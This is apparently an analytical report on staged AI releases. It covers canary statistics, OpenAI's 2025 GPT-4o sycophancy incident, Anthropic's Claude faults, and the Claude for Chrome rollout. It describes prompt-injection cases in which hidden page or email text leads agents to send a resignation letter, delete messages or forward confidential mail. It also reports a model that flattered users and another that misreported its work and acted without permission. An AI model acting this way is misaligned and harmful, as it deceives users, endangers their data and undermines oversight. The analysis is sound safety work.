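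A company can estimate its detection rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of tasks, including tasks that raised no alarm. Li and colleagues let an AI judge label most sessions, but they require every real failure to have some chance of a proper check, because otherwise the judge could miss one kind of failure forever. In their tests, one version of the method reached the 10% threshold with 896 checked sessions, compared with 3,045 when they checked every session, but it had to run nearly three times as many sessions.

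### Repeated tasks and rare customers

So far every task has had the same chance of failing. Suppose instead that the agent fails only for customers with an unusual setup, such as a shared mailbox that makes it send private replies to the whole firm. Ten of the service's 100,000 customers have this setup, and the agent fails on a tenth of their tasks. The full service still has ten failures a day, or one per 100,000 tasks on average.

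The canary, however, has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 50% when failures occur at random. The chance that none of its 1,000 customers has the setup is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If one does, that customer's 70 tasks will almost certainly include a failure. Running the canary for a year with the same customers wouldn't improve its chance of revealing the problem.

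The standard correction for repeated tasks gives nearly the same answer. With 70 tasks per customer and a correlation that works out to 0.1, it divides the 70,000 tasks by 1 + 69 × 0.1, or 7.9, leaving the equivalent of about 8,900 independent tasks. These have about an 8.5% chance of including a failure. Laboratory tests have the same limitation, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* warns against counting repeated runs of one task as independent trials.

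The company can also apply the rule of three to customers. If none of 1,000 customers has the problem, up to 3 in 1,000 might still have it across the service, which is 300 customers. The canary would need 30,000 different customers, or a new thousand every week for 30 weeks, to have a 95% chance of including the unusual setup. Running the canary longer without choosing new customers brings in few new people, as in Office's first ring.

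A quicker method is to choose some customers for their unusual setups, if engineers can guess which setups matter. The engineers should then report those customers' results separately, because an overall average can hide a group at special risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) makes this point about drugs.

### Failures that need scale

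Some failures happen only when more than one agent runs the new version. Suppose two customers' agents can get into an endless exchange of emails only when both run it. If the canary covers a random 1% of customers, it will include both agents in only one of every 10,000 email exchanges between customers' agents. If full service would have 50,000 of these exchanges a day, the canary would have about five a day, or 35 over the week. Even if none of those 35 became endless, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. Going from the canary to full service would multiply the number of ordinary tasks by 100, but the number of exchanges with both agents on the new version by 10,000.

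Other failures come from overloading something all the agents share, like the database behind Service Control in Google's outage. Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent sessions, and they leave groups of interacting agents to future work.

### Equal counts, unequal losses

A failure count gives a misaddressed lunch invitation the same weight as a leaked payroll. Suppose one mistake costs $50 and occurs once in 1,000 tasks, while another costs $5 million and occurs once in ten million. A canary of 70,000 tasks would show about 70 of the $50 mistakes but have only a 0.7% chance of showing a $5 million one. If none appeared, the company would estimate its average loss at five cents a task, when it is actually 55 cents.

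More data helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues note that sampling cannot limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. A clean record therefore doesn't limit the harm from the worst failures, but a spending cap or a ban on certain actions can.

Only a small part of an agent's work may be able to do lasting damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If the same share of the canary's tasks involved an irreversible action, there would be 560 such tasks. If none went wrong, that would show only that the failure rate for such tasks is below about one in 190.

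Companies should therefore count failures by type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count failures of a car's safety software without separating missed dangers from false alarms. It finds that such records can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts use them cautiously.

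### When evidence carries over to a wider scope

A clean record under a narrow scope is evidence about a failure under a wider one only if that failure could have happened under the narrow scope and the company would have noticed it. The company therefore needs a separate count for each kind of failure:

| Change | Evidence that carries over | Counts that restart at zero |
|---|---|---|
| More customers of the same kind | Failure rates on ordinary tasks | Failures that need many agents |
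| From drafting emails to sending them | Wrong names and facts, if the company logged users' corrections | Endless exchanges and other effects of sending |
| From approved actions to unapproved ones | The agent's own mistakes, if the company counted rejected requests | Harm from actions that nobody reviews |
| From short tasks to overnight runs | Mistakes that occur early in a task | Mistakes that build up over many steps |
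| New model or prompt | Little, without good reason to think the new version is no worse | Most of them |

Human approval can hide most of an agent's mistakes. Suppose the canary ran with approvals and produced no harmful actions, which leaves up to 43 a day possible at full service. If reviewers had been blocking nine in ten harmful actions, removing the approval step would raise that limit to 430. The number of requests they rejected would forecast harm without approval far better than the canary's clean record would.

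Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. If the chance is one in 10,000 at each step, it is 0.1% over a ten-step task and 9.5% over an overnight run of 1,000 steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for dangerous multi-step tasks, between a clean record on single attempts and the risk in use, which comes from many attempts. Errors can also accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that three leading models of the time had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing. If the damage was spread evenly, it was about 1.4% a round, and a stage limited to two rounds would have shown about 3%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed.

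A change in the mix of tasks is easier to handle. If purchases made up 5% of the canary's tasks and will make up 20% at full service, Li and colleagues' method gives each failure on a purchase four times the weight. The company must know both shares, and the ratio between them must have a limit. Reweighting can't correct for a canary that included no purchases.

Researchers disagree about when to restart the count. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests rules for groups of agents, calls for a new round of testing after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule. It holds that a new deployment can reuse the procedure but not the numbers. Salako and Muhammad define the conditions for a count almost as narrowly, so driving in a slightly different speed range belongs to a separate record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a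 more lenient approach, in which an old record can support a new version or environment if there is evidence that the system will be "no worse" there.

Under the strict rule, an agent whose developer updates it every two weeks would never have more than two weeks of evidence. The lenient rule is reasonable for a small correction within the same scope, but it is poorly suited to a new permission. The agent can still make all its old mistakes and can now also make new ones, so the company would need a separate argument that the new ones are rare.

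### Whether agents can outrun the problem

Robotaxi companies have driven too few miles to show how safe their cars are. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this problem a cyclic dependency, because only large-scale use can establish how safe the cars are, but uncertainty about their safety is a reason not to use them on a large scale.

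Agents can avoid this problem when failures are quick, obvious and spread evenly over tasks, because they accumulate tasks so fast. A company can then learn in an afternoon what would take a car fleet months. The hypothetical service would complete 275 million tasks in about nine months. Real services are large too, and a later study by Anthropic drew on about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months. If none of those sessions had contained a certain failure, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 133,000 sessions, or one in 78,000 counting each person once.

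Its advantage shrinks when failures are delayed and mostly silent. If the company gave everyone the new version without a canary, the agent would cause about ten failures on the first day, and the company would have a 3% chance of recognising one by evening. After a week that chance would be 78%, but the agent would have caused about 70 failures.

A large number of tool calls may also include little of the work that matters. In Anthropic's sample, software engineering made up nearly half of tool calls, and no other field more than a few per cent. A million such calls would include at most a few tens of thousands in finance, for example. The users also change. The number of people using Anthropic's coding agent doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a record from the autumn would have covered a rather different group.

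Agents can also change before a rollout has run long enough to bound the rate of a rare failure. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks, the hypothetical service would need 300 days without a failure to bring the upper bound on the rate down to the true rate, and the 1% canary would need 82 years. OpenAI gave its Dots agents new users and new abilities within about three months of their launch.

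## Two chatbot failures that early monitoring did not stop

An early stage can miss common failures as well as the rare ones in these calculations. In 2025, early checks at OpenAI and Anthropic failed to stop changes that made their chatbots worse for many people. Users in a small trial at OpenAI liked the faulty version. At Anthropic, the problem was at first so slight and irregular that engineers couldn't distinguish reports of it from the usual complaints.

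### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

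The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. The company takes a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

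The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering answer wins once approval has more than a third of the weight. Now suppose two changes each add eight percentage points to approval's 20%. Either one alone brings it to 28% and the honest answer still wins, so engineers who test the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. Both together bring it to 36%, and training starts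 to favor flattery.

### Good results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process. The company had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to block a launch, so a poor score for sycophancy might not have stopped the update either.

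Experienced model designers also talked to the new model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared it with the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' vague unease and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

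The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored it for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollout was nominally staged, but its last stage ended before most of the monitoring had begun. If OpenAI had stopped at 10% of users for the weekend, and that smaller group had still produced enough warning signs, the other 90% would never have had the new model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

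### Why a larger trial could have strengthened the wrong conclusion

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also counted them in the A/B test, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. It could not show whether the answers users liked were good for them. The side-by-side preferences had the same weakness, and the usage patterns probably did too, because people may well return to a chatbot that agrees with them. In Microsoft Word's trial of a new default view, by contrast, the users who commented were pleased, but the usage data showed a problem.

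Suppose that in 5% of rated conversations, the user is considering something harmful, such as stopping a medicine. The old model urges caution, and 40% of its ratings in these conversations are thumbs-up. The new model agrees with the user and gets 80%. In all other conversations, both models get 60%. Overall approval rises from 59% to 61%, and the entire rise comes from harmful answers.

With 1,000 ratings for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. A cautious team might hesitate over that result, especially if its testers were uneasy. With 100,000 ratings each, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4 points. The team could then be almost certain that users preferred the new model, but releasing it would still be a mistake.

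Sorting the ratings by subject would show that approval had doubled in conversations about stopping medication. But someone would have to suspect that higher approval was a bad sign there, which is harder when a dashboard marks every rise in green.

Ratings can also come too early to reflect harm. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. Users press thumbs-up soon after reading an answer, but someone who stops taking a medicine may not fall ill for weeks. A longer trial would help if users grew tired of the flattery and their ratings fell. It would help much less with detecting the harm, because few people would go back to an old conversation to change their rating.

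A larger audience did expose the problem quickly. OpenAI credits early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, without saying which mattered most. Individual examples can alarm a company in a way that an average rating cannot. Suppose one user in 100,000 posts a shocking conversation over a weekend. With 500 million users, that would produce 5,000 posts. A trial of 50,000 users would have only about a 39% chance of producing even one, and the company could easily dismiss a single post as a fluke. More users can therefore help if the company reads what they write, but if it only counts their ratings, the extra data can make it more confident in its mistake.

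### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches for these reasons based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback before launch. In its first account, OpenAI had already promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

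The commitment to act on testers' judgments is the most important of these, because it might have stopped the April update at the vibe checks. It will also be the hardest to keep. Experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many harmless updates, and a company that let each of them veto a launch would release very little. A workable version would give testers time to find a way to measure what seems wrong. This isn't difficult for sycophancy. Engineers could show the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether its assessment changes.

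The alpha phase should produce more written comments, which the A/B test lacked, but volunteers may like flattery as much as anyone else. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, though it still measures approval.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become worse in two areas, deception and asking for authorisation. The rules of 2025 may not have been the reason for the decision, but they call for decisions of this kind. A company that used its deception tests only to track progress could have released the model in October as planned.

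### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The faults arose in the company's servers and software and did not involve the training of its Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offers it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

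The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to the servers for this version and got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

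About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of affected Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably would too. One person could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

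The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. The setting occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code the model wrote might contain obvious errors. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

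The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token and then chooses at random among the most likely ones. Some operations on Google's chips used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes left out of the choice. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

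But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut could return completely wrong results with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so replaying old requests would not have exposed the fault reliably.

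### Why Anthropic's engineers were slow to find them

Anthropic's engineers used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released changes to small canary groups first. These checks didn't detect the decline users were reporting. One reason, McAllister writes, is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result may show no decline.

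Averaging hid the first fault as well. Suppose that normal requests fail 10% of the time and misrouted ones 20%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. By Xia and colleagues' rule of thumb, engineers would need about 2.3 million requests in each group to detect that rise. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 6,000. But if they compared misrouted requests directly with the others, about 200 in each group would be enough, because the difference between the two kinds of server was large all along.

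Engineers would have had to think of that comparison first. They usually compare an old version with a new one, but here both kinds of server were running Sonnet 4. An evaluation that bypassed the faulty routing could not have found the problem, however many questions it contained.

Complaints were the other signal. In early August there were few, and engineers could not easily tell them from the usual variation. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another, and Anthropic had no clear way to match them with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change engineers had made that day.

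Privacy rules slowed the search further. They limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the answers that had gone wrong. The rules protect users, and a company should not drop them lightly to make debugging easier. But it needs another way to see its mistakes, such as asking users for permission to examine a particular conversation.

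Anthropic diagnosed the faults in stages. On 9 September its status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two separate faults as resolved and said the company was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. Three days later Anthropic found that the second fault had also affected an older model, Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

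A larger sample would have helped Anthropic if engineers had also broken the results down by server, chip and model. OpenAI needed a different measure, because the one it had went up as the model got worse, and a larger sample would only have made that misleading result more precise.

### The same difficulty with Claude Code in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports. In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the problems to three changes in the product around the model.

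On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

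On 26 March, engineers tried to save money and time for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but by mistake it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool use, and some probably reached their usage limits faster.

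This fault passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the fault in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

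On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy, along with an instruction to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. If the drop was from, say, 70% to 67% of tasks, detecting it would take about 3,800 independent tasks per prompt version, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same tasks.

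The six changes took between four days and five weeks to correct:

| Change | Introduced | Main correction | Days | Why early checks let it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | It affected few requests at first |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | The release process had no test for them |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) | 9 (17) | It came and went with unrelated conditions |
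| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Anthropic accepted a small loss in its tests |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | It needed an idle session, and other changes hid it |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | The first evaluations showed no decline |

The methods Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent a repeat. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It credits users' reports with finally allowing it to find them. The methods may still have helped. Anthropic could immediately rule out its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses Claude, and the system that runs the models. The 2025 faults had been in the system that runs the models, and continuous tests of that system would be a natural way to rule out such faults. The new faults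 were in Claude Code's settings, memory and instructions, which such tests may not cover.

As in 2025, the faults overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms users described depended on when they used the program and which features they relied on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, two days before Anthropic added the word limits. By then so many people were unhappy that a further increase in complaints would have been hard to notice or explain. Anthropic's executives had first attributed the problems to deliberate changes in speed and token use, according to Fortune (2026).

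Anthropic has promised broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It has also promised a longer observation period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make Claude less capable. These measures fit the faults fairly well, but an observation period would reveal a fault like the lost reasoning only if enough users in the early group returned to a session after an hour away.

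### What carries over to agents

These cases mostly concern the quality of answers, but Claude Code is an agent, and it kept using its tools while losing track of why it was using them. This is mainly a nuisance for a programmer who reviews the code, but an agent with permission to delete records or pay invoices could do lasting damage in the same state.

Recovery from mistakes is also less reassuring for agents. If a task takes 50 requests to the model and 0.8% of requests independently go to the wrong server, about a third of tasks will include at least one misrouted request. Sticky routing would concentrate the misrouted requests in fewer tasks. When a misrouted request produces a clumsy paragraph or a line of broken code, the agent can often fix it in a later step, but it may have no way to reverse a payment to the wrong supplier.

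User approval can mislead a company about agents for much the same reason it did with GPT-4o. According to Pearl, GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly less lazy, meaning less prone to doing less than it should, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and would go ahead without asking permission. Many users would probably still approve of such an agent, because they would see a finished task and a confident report. If the company compared versions by ratings or completed tasks, the worse one could score higher, and a larger trial would make its lead look more certain.

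Developers have better evidence about actions than about advice. If an agent reports that it sent an invoice, the mail server's log shows whether it did, and a record of permissions shows whether anyone approved it. Engineers can therefore count false reports and unauthorised actions without asking users for their opinions. No log shows whether ChatGPT was right to encourage someone's impulsive decision, or whether an agent was wise to accept a supplier's terms, so a person still needs to review a sample of such judgments.

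Users helped expose the problems at both companies because they were reading the answers. When a company lets an agent act without approval, it loses many of the people who would have complained. An email agent that works through the night may have no reader until morning, or none at all if its owner has come to trust it. A supplier who receives a mistaken message has no feedback button and may not want to report a mistake in its favor.

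## Browser agents released first to small groups of subscribers

A browser agent opens web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user, often on sites where the user is already logged in. Some of the pages it reads may come from people who want it to misbehave. Anthropic and OpenAI both released browser agents to small groups of paying subscribers first. A small release can reveal an agent's own mistakes, but much less about what attackers will do once millions of people use the product.

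### How text on a page becomes an instruction

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can mistake part of the page for an instruction. Planting such text is called prompt injection. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an attack of this kind on the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions hidden in an email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

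Anthropic explained in November 2025 that browser agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and the agent can act on it in many ways. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

### The August 2025 pilot

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension called Claude for Chrome. The plan cost $200 a month, according to Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users*. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users decided which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before risky actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could also choose an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic blocked Claude from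 sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content.

Before the pilot, Anthropic had tested attacks on the agent in autonomous mode, using 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's messages after reading an email that posed as a request from the employer's security team. The safeguards, which included better standing instructions for handling sensitive requests, lowered the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

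The 11.2% is a share of attacks, not of ordinary tasks. Willison (2025) called it "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic said it wanted the rate much closer to zero before making the extension more widely available.

### More users and more abilities at every step

Three weeks later, Anthropic had expanded the pilot tenfold. The 2025 steps in the table below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

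| Date | Who had access | What Claude could newly do | Evidence about attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read pages, click and navigate | 11.2% success with safeguards |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue while the user is in another tab | None in the release notes |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs; find its way around Gmail, Slack and other common sites | None in the release notes |
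| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Run on a schedule; carry out an approved plan without asking again | About 1% success on a new test |
| 18 December | All paying subscribers | Repeat recorded tasks; take work from the Claude desktop app and Claude Code | None in the release notes |
| 2026 | All paying subscribers, now as a finished product | Act without the user's approval of each step | 0% to 0.3% success on a harder test |

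Every expansion in 2025 increased both exposure and scope. The price of entry also fell, and by December a subscriber needed only the Pro plan, which cost $20 a month according to ITdaily's *Anthropic releases Claude as a Chrome extension for paying users*. The 2026 step mainly widened the scope, because all paying subscribers already had access.

Anthropic took the September steps before it had published any improvement on the August figures. On 29 September it also made a new model, Sonnet 4.5, the default. Its later tests suggest that the change of model did little to stop attacks. With the pilot's original safeguards, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7% against the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards by 29 September, but its release notes don't list any such change.

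The most important change is probably to approvals. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a setting that lets Claude work through a task without stopping for permission at every step. A separate automated check compares consequential actions, such as sending a message, with what the user asked for, and blocks any that don't match. Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic offered the new panel to Max and Team subscribers first and left the extension off by default for Enterprise customers. At general availability, automatic approval became the default, though users can switch it off.

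A mode close to the pilot's experimental one is therefore now standard. A clean record from users who approved each risky action is poor evidence that this mode is safe. The laboratory tests are more relevant because Anthropic ran them in autonomous mode from the start.

### Why falling attack rates are hard to interpret

The published attack success rates, first 11.2%, then about 1%, then nearly zero, come from three different tests. In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded 10.7% of the time against the August version of the extension and 1.4% against the new version with the Opus 4.5 model. Both versions faced the same attacker, so this was a real improvement. Anthropic said the improvement had informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, but that a 1%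 rate was still a meaningful risk.

By 2026, the attacks in the evaluation that Anthropic had first developed for the pilot all failed against three of its newer models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced the evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the older Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025.

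Anthropic had used roughly that combination of model and safeguards when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and, a month later, to all paying subscribers. The November safeguards had cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in the old test, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% in the new one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had changed the grading and other test settings, but it suggests that the safeguards worked well against the attacks Anthropic knew about and hardly at all against better ones.

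Newer models do much better on the same test. Without added safeguards, 3.8% of attacks against Opus 5 succeeded. None succeeded after Anthropic added detectors for suspicious page content and the automated check on actions. With these safeguards, 0.3% of attacks against Fable 5 succeeded, all in scenarios where little harm was possible.

System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and risks, give similar results. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and represent the attacks that users will meet. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a fall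 from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, also over 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The two companies' models may not have faced the same attacks, so these figures can't reliably rank them. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements, according to VentureBeat.

An average over many attacks can also understate the danger. Suppose 99 of 100 attacks never work and one always does. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the one that works will use only that one.

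### Why a quiet pilot says little about attackers

Attackers have little reason to target a product with few users. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, one user in 100 encounters it, and it works on 10% of those who do, earning $100 each time. In a pilot with 1,000 users, ten would encounter the attack and it would work on one of them, earning $100. The attacker would need 50,000 users to break even. The Chrome Web Store's *Claude* page listed 9 million users in 2026, enough for the same attack to earn $900,000.

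Better safeguards raise the number of users at which an attack becomes profitable. If its success rate falls from 10% to 1.4%, the attack needs about 357,000 users to pay for itself, but with 9 million users it would still earn $126,000. The calculations for accidental failures used a constant failure rate as the service grows, but attacks may be absent at 10,000 users and common at a million. Seeing no attacks in the smaller group therefore can't put an upper limit on attacks in the larger one.

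A small pilot can still face some attacks, though far fewer kinds than a popular product would. A single user with access to valuable secrets can be worth attacking, and a page written to trick one company's agent may trick another's. Security researchers also attack new products so they can publish their findings.

The choice of volunteers weakens the evidence further. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start on trusted sites and to avoid those with financial, legal or medical information. This advice was sensible for limiting damage, but it also kept the agent away from much of what a thief would want. Volunteers also probably watch the agent more closely than someone who schedules a task to run every night.

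Some successful attacks would also go unreported. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to reply to meeting requests, and a hidden instruction makes it forward confidential emails to an outsider as well. The user gets the replies and may never learn of the theft. The announcements of these expansions include test results, but not how many attacks the pilot's users encountered or how many succeeded.

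### What developers say they learn from real use

Anthropic replies that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. This is a strong argument for some kinds of pilot. Engineers working from a list of test sites might never think of an old supplier portal, but real users will take the agent there within days. Ordinary browsing can also show how often a safeguard mistakes a harmless page for an attack, even if nobody attacks the agent.

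Real use can reveal attacks as well. Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on a growing library of successful attacks, drawn from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't say how many come from each source. OpenAI credits its own automated red-teaming with finding the new class of attacks that prompted a security update to Atlas, so laboratory tests can sometimes find attacks before attackers do. One of Anthropic's system cards also lists a live bug bounty, which gives outsiders a reason to attack even a product with few users.

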